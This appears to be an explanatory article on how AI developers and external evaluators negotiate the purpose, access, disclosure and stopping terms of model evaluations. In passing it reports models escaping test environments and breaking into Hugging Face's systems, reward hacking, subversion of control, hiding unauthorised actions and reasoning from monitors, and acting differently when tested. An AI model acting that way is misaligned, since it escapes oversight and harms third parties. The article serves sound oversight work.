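# Scoping agreements and access negotiation between AI developers and external evaluators

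## What is settled before an outside team tests an AI model?

A scope agreement sets the terms on which an AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, lets outside organisations test a model it has trained. These organisations, called external evaluators, test a developer's models or examine its safety practices and report what they find. Much of this work happens before the public can use the model, so the evaluator needs the developer's permission to access it. The two sides have to settle in advance what the test is for, what the evaluator may see, what it may publish and when the work ends.

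These terms limit what readers can conclude from a result. A report that a model showed no dangerous behaviour deserves much more weight if the evaluator chose the tests and could look into the model's training than if the evaluator had only four days with the finished product.

### The parties and what they produce

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the longest-established evaluators, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own and is funded by donations. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies model behaviour. Some evaluators are businesses, such as the security-testing firm Irregular and the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients. Governments also have their own teams, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

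The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, acknowledges that few organisations can do outside testing rigorously and securely. People also move between developers and evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR, and that some White House officials and AI executives consider the established evaluators too close to the companies. Developers and safety officials answered that the field has always been close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

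An evaluation usually ends in a written report. The developer often summarizes it in the system card, the document it publishes with a new model to describe tests and risks, and the evaluator may publish a longer version. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) shows how a report's contents depend on the work evaluators are asked to do. For GPT-5, outside teams ran tests of their own design, including a virology exam from the biosecurity group SecureBio. For gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI was running costly experiments to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with it. Evaluators reviewed the method instead of repeating the experiments and made recommendations. OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the rest. OpenAI has also asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a model and score how much its guidance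 would help a novice.

An outside evaluation does not certify a model. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR never intended to claim it had audited anything. The Frontier Model Forum also points to a lack of technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities, which makes results from different evaluators hard to compare. AI developers and evaluators still have to negotiate much of what standards would settle in an older field.

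### How the practice grew

- In March 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, published the first report on METR's list of evaluations, covering OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.
- Over the next two years tests before release became routine, mostly through an interface for sending inputs and reading outputs; for its o3 model, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey, evaluators received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final candidate.
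- In February and March 2026 METR ran a pilot risk assessment with four developers.
- In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, which Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, count as the first embedded assessment, meaning an evaluation by outsiders who work inside the developer with employee-like access.
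- In July and August 2026 METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, investigating how its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.
- In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed.
- On 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded evaluators.

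The November agreements were narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had pledged on 12 September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed a programme that nobody had forced on OpenAI. He also noted that the company tied it to its White House Accord commitments without mentioning Altman's pledge, and he read the omission as a retreat. A public pledge is a poor guide to what access an evaluator will get, compared with the signed terms.

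### The four terms and the papers that hold them

Purpose is the question the evaluation should answer and the decision, if any, that the answer should inform. Access covers which model versions, documents and staff the evaluator may use, and how closely it may examine the model. Black-box access lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets it examine the model's internals. Disclosure terms set who may learn the findings, what the evaluator may publish and what the developer may remove before publication. Stopping conditions are the agreed events, dates or results that end or pause the work.

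Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one agreement. In a six-week pilot, Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task). Its staff get access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents. Transluce has editorial control of its report, though OpenAI may request redactions.

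The terms also affect one another. Transluce may test the internal-only model but may not publish results about it. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public will read only about released models. A list of what an evaluator could see is therefore hard to interpret without the publication terms.

Transluce's description covers stopping conditions least fully. It includes a length for the testing and a way to handle disputes, but no event that would halt the testing early. In two such events, which came to light in late July 2026, models under test at UK AISI and at Irregular reached real systems on the internet, outside the simulated targets the evaluators had set up. OpenAI (2026) then committed to reviewing how it agrees on scope and stopping conditions for outside tests, and how the parties notify each other when something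 goes wrong.

The terms may be in one contract or spread across several documents. In a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), the evaluator promises to keep what it learns secret. A services contract typically covers payment, liability and ownership of the work, and an attached statement of work lists the tasks and dates of one engagement. An evaluator who tests a released model through an ordinary account may be bound only by the terms of service, the standard conditions that every customer accepts.

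OpenAI's evaluators sign NDAs, and the contract excerpts that the company published in 2025 resemble procurement paperwork, in which the evaluator is a "Supplier" that performs "Services". The supplier must keep the terms of the agreement itself confidential, so an evaluator under that clause needs written permission even to describe the conditions it worked under. This helps explain why Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats OpenAI's consent to such a description as an essential part of the deal. For embedded work, OpenAI's protocols also cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

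### Bargaining positions

The developer usually has more bargaining power. It controls the model, sets the release date and in most cases can turn an evaluator away. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers engage evaluators at the stage and depth most likely to produce useful results, and an effective assessment gives the evaluator only the minimum information necessary. In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI approves individual staff members and decides every later request for more access. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Henry Papadatos, director of SaferAI, told Curi that companies' current transparency efforts are good but depend only on their goodwill, which he does not think is enough.

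The evaluator brings scarce expertise and, more importantly, credibility. A developer that vouches for its own model will not persuade many sceptics, and OpenAI cites protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason for using outside evaluators. But evaluators stay credible only while readers believe they could have reported bad news. They can protect their credibility by declining poor terms, or by accepting them and describing them in the report.

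Payment seems to matter less than access. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators and states that no payment depends on the results. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though it takes free access and tokens, the units in which developers meter the use of a model. An evaluator that turns down a fee still has a larger dependence on the developer, because no one else can offer access to the same unreleased model.

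An evaluator can also test a model without the developer. Of the fifteen model evaluation reports METR lists, three involved no company, all on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR does this kind of work after release, so it is an alternative to accepting a bad deal but comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

Many clauses are easier to understand in light of what each side fears. Leaks are a major concern for developers, especially when evaluators are embedded with their staff. Charnock and colleagues point out that an embedded evaluator may overhear conversations unrelated to the assessment or learn how engineers approach a problem, and both would be valuable to a competitor. Evaluators have adopted practices to address this concern. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly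 involved know which developer they are working with.

Delay is a more ordinary worry, because staff have to vet the evaluators, set up their access and answer their questions, often while preparing a launch. Liability is harder to plan for. A test can damage a third party's systems, as the July incidents showed, and an evaluator's files can end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. The developer may also get bad publicity, for instance if an evaluator finds that a monitoring system does not work as well as the developer has publicly claimed.

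Charnock and colleagues concede that voluntary schemes make this worse, because a developer can avoid the legal and reputational risks of scrutiny by refusing it. They answer that developers will largely have to bear those risks, since assessments are meant to find such problems, and that a developer may gain some reputation in return. The first point is hard to dispute, but it is much less clear whether the reward is large enough to bring in a reluctant developer.

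Evaluators fear producing a truthful report of a test that could not have found the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint, which were common until recently, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Deeper access alone would not solve this. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings carry little weight in the developer's decisions.

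Evaluators also fear that developers will stop them from publishing their findings. OpenAI reviews and approves evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In one documented case, METR (2025) removed a reference to an unpublished draft from its post about gpt-oss at OpenAI's request, but left its conclusions unchanged. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about how a developer would use the same power on a damaging finding.

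The fear of losing future access is the hardest of these fears to observe from outside, because it can arise without any threat from the developer. For example, Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. An evaluator in that position has a reason to choose its words carefully, even if nobody at the developer has asked it to.

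### An invented engagement

This case and both organisations in it are invented. A developer has nearly finished an agentic model and plans to release it in four weeks. The model carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision by writing and running code, browsing the web and sending messages. The developer invites a six-person evaluation organisation to test it and sends an NDA and a two-page statement of work.

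Under the developer's draft agreement, the evaluator would check the company's finding that the model refuses harmful requests. The evaluator would rather test whether the model takes unauthorised actions and hides them from its supervisors. The developer offers black-box access to a near-final checkpoint, but the evaluator also wants earlier checkpoints and records of the model's reasoning. The draft requires the developer's written approval before any publication, while the evaluator would accept the removal of trade secrets and little else. The draft also ends the work on release day, regardless of what the tests have found. The evaluator wants the right to pause the tests if the model reaches a real system, and to take a serious finding to someone senior before the launch.

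The developer and the evaluator are both short of time, but delays hurt the evaluator more. A team of six has 120 person-days in four working weeks. If the lawyers need the first week and the developer wants a week to review the report before release, 60 person-days remain. The release date is fixed, so each further day of negotiation takes six more person-days from the evaluation. The developer also loses something if the talks fail, because it would have no outside evaluation to cite in its system card. The terms the evaluator can get depend in good part on how much that matters to the developer.

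## Who decides which question the evaluation answers?

In the invented engagement, the developer wants an outside check that its model refuses harmful requests, while the evaluator wants to know whether the model takes unauthorised actions and hides them. An evaluator can test refusals by sending requests to the finished model and reading the replies. To find hidden misbehaviour, it would have to watch the model work through long tasks, read its reasoning and perhaps examine earlier checkpoints. The parties can work out what access the evaluator needs once they have settled the question, but if the developer fixes the access first, it also limits which questions the evaluator can take up.

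Publication and stopping conditions also depend on the evaluation's purpose. Findings need a public report if they are meant to reassure the public, but may not if they are meant for a developer's engineers. People also need to know what the evaluator set out to learn before they can tell whether the evaluation is finished or whether a result is serious enough to interrupt it.

A good statement of purpose also lists what the evaluation leaves out. In September 2026, METR (2026) summarized its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With ten business days of access and five test tasks, METR tried to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR added that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and had not assessed the model's alignment,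 meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. If METR had not stated these exclusions, a reader who heard that it had examined the model could easily have felt reassured on both points.

### Three functions

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum sorts outside evaluations by their function for the developer: confirmation, robustness or supplementation.

An evaluator hired for confirmation checks the developer's work. It may rerun the developer's tests, review their design, or check whether the results support the conclusion about safety. These methods catch different mistakes. Someone reviewing the design might notice that a set of questions about pathogens measures knowledge of general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, but would miss a scoring error that appears only when somebody runs the test. Rerunning every test takes a lot of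 work, so evaluators more often repeat only those with results that are surprising or close to a threshold. If the outcome is favourable, readers can conclude that the developer reasoned soundly about the risks it considered, but they learn nothing about risks it never tested for.

In a robustness assessment, the evaluator chooses how to test the developer's safety claims, and may attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. If a claim holds up, readers know that it doesn't rest entirely on the developer's choice of tests. But a report that no attack succeeded means little unless readers also know how skilled the attackers were and how long they had.

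Supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, as when OpenAI asked biologists to try their own scenarios on a model. The Forum describes this work as more about designing specialised tests or adding capacity than about evaluating safety claims. It can improve the developer's assessment a good deal, but it is not a second opinion.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, and that developers might add robustness testing as a model gets closer. This is a reasonable way to use scarce evaluators, but the developer's own tests usually determine how far from the threshold a model appears to be. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the developer will skip robustness testing when it is most needed.

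All three functions also start from the developer's claims or gaps in its capacity. This is unsurprising in a document about the practices of the Forum's members, but it leaves little room for an evaluator who wants to investigate a risk the developer has made no claims about.

### Reviewing an argument or building one

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues for its estimate of how much danger its models pose, and has also assessed the company independently. In an early review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

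METR (2026) was more critical of the February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued in it that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely.

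METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR therefore judged the argument poor but the risk low. If its remit had covered only the argument, readers would have learned that Anthropic's case was weak and might have inferred that the model was dangerous. It would be worse to infer from a good argument that a model is safe. A developer can argue carefully from its evidence and still be wrong about the risk because it looked in the wrong place.

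On 5 November 2026 METR published two reports on Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was limited to what Anthropic had claimed about its summer models. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was able to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research that autumn. According to NPR, METR's findings on that speedup raised concern in the field about how close the top companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself.

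A review can still uncover a lot if the evaluator sees the evidence behind a claim. Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

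Other reviews are much more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Readers who see that an outside group has reviewed a safety argument need to find out how extensive the review was.

An evaluator can also choose one question and put it to several developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the result of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, in which AI agents operate inside a company without its authorisation. Because METR put the same question to all four companies, readers have some basis for comparing the answers. Reviews of each company's own claims are harder to compare, since each company chooses how to word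 its claims.

### What OpenAI asked for, and what it agreed to

On 22 September 2026 OpenAI published four priority areas for outside evaluators and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) gives the two definitions on which they rest. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. It should also state the assumptions, the uncertainties and the remaining risk.

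One of the four areas is safety cases, from training to public release. OpenAI wants evaluators to ask whether the evidence holds up, whether its teams kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or getting round restrictions. An evaluator could not answer the second question by testing a model, because it concerns how staff behaved.

Evaluators would also test the safeguards around a model. They would try to defeat OpenAI's protections against misuse in biology and cyber security, and test under realistic conditions how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes (closed environments for running code). *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that OpenAI will also admit outside evaluators to its investigations of AI incidents. The principles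 give a developer time to fix problems before the evaluator publishes.

OpenAI expected different evaluators to take different parts of this programme. For the first phase, it chose alignment and safeguards in training and internal use. The four evaluators it named in November received very different questions.

METR has the most freedom. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its experiments as it learns more. The search includes failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, so a serious discovery would be evidence about OpenAI's monitoring as well as the model. If METR finds nothing, the reassurance applies only to that run. The two organisations have also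 provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce's question is how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and reward hacking. This is close to what the Forum calls a methodology review. A good result would justify more trust in OpenAI's tests but would not establish that its models are honest, because a sound test can still produce an alarming score.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. That seems fair, and in the Forum's terms it is mostly supplementation. The work may well make the models safer, but it fits poorly in a programme that OpenAI presents as independent assessment.

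Apollo Research has the most precisely worded remit. It will test four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control:

- Training did not incentivize subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
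- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposed almost the same list in October, but the small changes since then matter. In the October list, the claim about evaluations was that they suggest the model has no propensity for subversion. To defend that claim, a developer must argue from test results to the model's underlying tendencies, and so must address the possibility that the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Earlier joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI had shown that awareness of being evaluated affects models' behaviour. The November claim is easier to defend because it is true whenever strong tests elicit no subversion.

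The claim about reasoning has changed in a similar way. Apollo originally wanted developers to be able to say that subversive reasoning "would be detected", which requires monitors that work in practice. The claim is now that such reasoning is detectable, which can be true even if nobody is monitoring it.

Charnock and colleagues recommended that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that apply to those agents, and model alignment. None of OpenAI's four evaluators focuses mainly on security controls and permissions, which is surprising so soon after the Hugging Face incident.

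### Testing claims or gathering evidence

Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, an approach borrowed from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make all four claims about subversion with confidence to continue developing frontier AI safely. A failed claim would therefore bear directly on the decision to continue development. The claims cover training, testing, internal use and detection, so a developer that accepts all four cannot easily leave out an awkward stage.

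Stated claims also protect the evaluator. If a developer claims that no model attempted subversion during internal use, one confirmed attempt refutes the claim, and the developer can hardly object that the finding was outside the evaluator's scope.

OpenAI is moving in the same direction, at least in what it publishes. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It also calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

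Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this gets the order backwards. In Cotra's view, companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned to do well on the benchmark. Nobody can confidently bound the risk even over months, because AI that improves AI research might change the situation suddenly.

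Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses about risk, testing them in varied ways and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Competitors face social and legal barriers to exchanging such details privately, so they learn from one another mainly through publication. Publication would also let outside scientists, who gain less than company staff from moving fast, help set standards. And it would expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, since readers could check how they reached their conclusions. Cotra cites METR's report on the Hugging Face incident as a fairly successful attempt, although the report describes METR's methods without sharing its prompts or code.

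Cotra's objection only partly applies to Apollo's claims, because an evaluator drafted them with testing in mind. They are still imprecise, so Apollo will have to decide how much reward for deceptive behaviour counts as an incentive and which evaluations count as strong. Those decisions could be more useful than the verdicts, since later agreements could adopt them. But even a claim with a number in it can leave room for dispute, as Anthropic's "factor of 2" shows.

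Cotra's proposal has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the developer agreeing to release the evidence. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of its judgment on trust, which is what Cotra hoped to avoid. For a first engagement, the best plan may be an open investigation that ends with a list of precise claims for the next evaluator to test. METR's freedom within a single training run is closer to this than Apollo's fixed list.

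More access would not settle which question an evaluation answers. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure useful results now that companies have promised to open their operations to evaluators. In its November work, METR had a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other data, yet much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An internal document or training record helps answer a question only if the evaluator knows what they would expect to find if the answer were different.

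Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. That is a good reason to grant access, but an evaluator could understand the systems that well without having agreed on a question to answer.

### Two clauses for the invented engagement

The developer in the invented case might offer a purpose clause like this:

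> The Evaluator will review the Developer's tests of harmful requests and comment on whether the results support the Developer's conclusion that the Model refuses them.

At best, the tests are sound and the model refuses harmful requests. That result is useful to anyone worried about misuse, but it does not show what the model does on its own initiative. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon, yet delete a customer's files while fixing a software bug and omit the deletion from its summary.

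The evaluator might reply with a stronger clause:

> The Evaluator will investigate whether the Model, while carrying out long tasks on a computer, takes actions that its instructions do not permit and conceals them from its supervisors. Before testing begins, the parties will define unauthorised action and concealment in writing. The Evaluator will choose the tasks and may change them in response to results. It will report what it found, which parts of the question it could not answer, and its opinion of the Developer's own tests. The Developer will consider these findings before deciding whether to release the Model.

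Suppose the evaluator runs 300 varied tasks and finds no concealed action. By a common rule of thumb, if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 1 per cent. The evaluator could then report that its results are consistent with a rate between zero and about 1 per cent on tasks of this kind. If customers ran 100,000 such tasks a day, a 1 per cent rate would mean 1,000 concealed actions daily. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator would have noticed every concealed action and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

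A single confirmed case would be easier to interpret, because it would show that the model can hide an unauthorised action, however rarely it does so. Under the stronger clause, the developer would have to consider that before the launch.

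## How much access do evaluators need, and how much do they get?

A search for concealed actions needs deeper access than a test of refusals, but developers and evaluators have lacked a common vocabulary for describing access. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues) proposed one. It distinguishes how closely an evaluator can examine the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. Generous access in one of these respects can obscure poor access in another. A team with the model's complete internals and three days may well learn less than a team with ordinary access, good documentation and a month.

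### The three access levels

At the lowest level, AL1, the evaluator gets black-box access and minimal information. It can question the model, read the outputs (sometimes with the reasoning) and try to get around its refusals. This is enough to find many problems, but not to show with much confidence that a problem is absent. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, an evaluator needs about 30,000 attempts to be fairly sure of seeing a dangerous answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts. The evaluator must also trust the developer about which version it is testing and which filters are on. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk, although in their reading it also meets what the EU's code of practice calls "best practice".

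AL2 combines substantial information with grey-box access, a limited view of the model's internals. This can include log-probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The evaluator can add up the logarithms for a whole answer:

log P(answer) = log P(first token) + log P(second token, given the first) + ...

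A single calculation then yields the 1-in-10,000 figure that would otherwise take tens of thousands of attempts to estimate. But the figure covers only one exact wording, and a dangerous answer can usually be worded in many ways. An evaluator who knows which tests the developer ran can also concentrate on what those tests missed. AL2 might suit a release with a significant jump in capabilities. Evaluators cannot retrain the model at this level, so they cannot find out what an attacker who stole the model could get from it with further training.

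At AL3 the evaluator gets comprehensive information and white-box access. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, to see whether a little training brings out an ability that seemed absent. It can use gradients, which measure how small changes would alter the output, to search systematically for inputs that defeat a safeguard. It can also study activations, the intermediate values the model computes, for signs that the model treats tests differently from real work. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate risk assessments, and suggest it where capabilities have changed sharply or a release decision depends on the result. But researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's intentions from its activations, so even an AL3 evaluator may be unable to explain why a model did something. Access to the model's internals also cannot show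 whether company staff read the alerts from its monitors.

The short definitions of the levels leave out time, so an agreement for "AL2 access" should also specify the number of days. Evaluators have had anything from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short test limits what any evaluator can find, probably most at the higher levels, where setting up the fine-tuning and reading the documents alone take days.

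Some agreements also don't fit any of the levels. Transluce's pilot, for example, combines black-box access with internal documents that go well beyond minimal information. The levels are useful as shorthand, but a contract still needs to list what the evaluator gets.

### Refusals, reasoning and checkpoints

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters. If an evaluator asks for help with a toxin and the model refuses, the evaluator learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have helped. This matters because someone may later find a way around the refusal. A "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse, lets the evaluator measure the model's ability, and comparing it with the ordinary version shows how much protection the safeguards add. METR and SecureBio have tested such versions. However, helpful-only versions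 are a poor guide to what the released model will do on its own initiative, because the developer has trained the two differently.

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and customers often see only a summary of it. The full text helps evaluators work out why a model failed a task. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, may have declined without saying so, or may have given up because a tool was broken. The reasoning may also show that the model suspected it was being tested. But it is an incomplete record of what the model computes, and training can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out, so innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence than a written plan to deceive.

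Intermediate checkpoints help an evaluator find out how a behaviour arose. If an early checkpoint hides unauthorised actions and the final one appears not to, later training may have removed the behaviour or taught the model to hide it better. An evaluator with both versions can design tests to tell these possibilities apart, but one with only the final version may not know to look for the behaviour. Apollo Research adds that some of the most severe risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to poison its successor.

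The phrase "early checkpoint" can be misleading in a contract. OpenAI has supported tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4, but such a checkpoint may be only a few weeks older than the released model. The evaluator can then start testing before the launch but can learn little about how the model developed. Evaluators who want to study training should specify which stages they need checkpoints from.

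### What changed after 2024

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument against relying on black-box tests in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that white-box access would let auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret models more thoroughly and fine-tune them. They also asked for "outside-the-box" access to information such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, so that auditors could examine how a company had built its model and design better tests. They responded to concerns about risk by arguing that developers could combine technical, physical and legal safeguards.

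Developers seem to have moved much further on outside-the-box access than on white-box access. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR received unredacted internal materials and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In early 2026, the four developers in METR's pilot shared their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. Yet in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues described evaluators who were often restricted to black-box access, had days rather than weeks, and received limited information that they often could not verify. Of the four organisations OpenAI chose in November, only Goodfire has a remit focused on model internals.

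Part of the reason may be that evaluators' questions have changed. Casper and colleagues were mostly concerned with what an auditor could learn about a model. After the Hugging Face incident, evaluators also wanted to know how a company contains its models and who responds when something goes wrong, which they can't learn from gradients.

### Working inside the developer

In their later work on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues describe three channels through which evaluators could gather information. The first is infrastructure, which includes monitoring systems, sandboxes, training environments and internal models. The second is access to staff, which could include interviews, questionnaires, demonstrations, meetings and messaging channels. The third is documents, which include test results, incident reports and AI agent logs.

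The channels are most useful together. A written policy might require a person to review every serious alert within a day. An evaluator could use the logs to calculate how long alerts stayed open. An engineer might then explain that alerts from one system go to an inbox that nobody has checked since a reorganisation. An evaluator who had only the policy would miss this and report that the company has a sound procedure.

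Evaluators can work in the developer's office and still lack access they need. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data. The volume of material also forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

"Employee-like access" is a vague standard, because an employee in marketing and one who runs safety tests can open very different files. Charnock and colleagues instead propose access parity, which would give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. This is fairly easy to apply, since the parties can ask whether the developer's own risk team can open a given file, and they don't have to list every system in advance. But if a company keeps its risk team away from the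 training code, or has never assigned anyone to a particular risk, an evaluator with equal access will have the same blind spots.

Charnock and colleagues therefore add that the evaluator should receive any further information it requests unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which the developer should share. The developer would then have to justify withholding information, whereas under the Frontier Model Forum's principle of minimum necessary information, the evaluator has to justify its request.

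A stated reason also helps the parties find a way to meet the objection. If a log contains customers' personal data, the developer can remove the data and hand over the rest. A developer could still refuse every awkward request by calling the material confidential, so the rule needs some outside check. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI provides part of that check, because Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. But the pilot's published terms do not oblige OpenAI to explain a refusal.

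### Anthropic's terms with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to 春夏冬 (2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), the six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as fully as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company supplied hardware and a place to work. This comes close to access parity. Boero (2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*) reported that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic can require some redactions.

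Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of this information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

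Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded work is hard for another team to repeat because it relies on private systems and conversations with staff, whereas a set of questions can be rerun on a released model.

METR published its first high-access assessment three weeks after the announcement. METR reported that Anthropic's researchers, like its own, were significantly uncertain about what the evidence meant. Equal access can help outsiders understand the evidence as well as the developer does, but the developer's understanding may be limited.

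### The dispute over OpenAI's pledge

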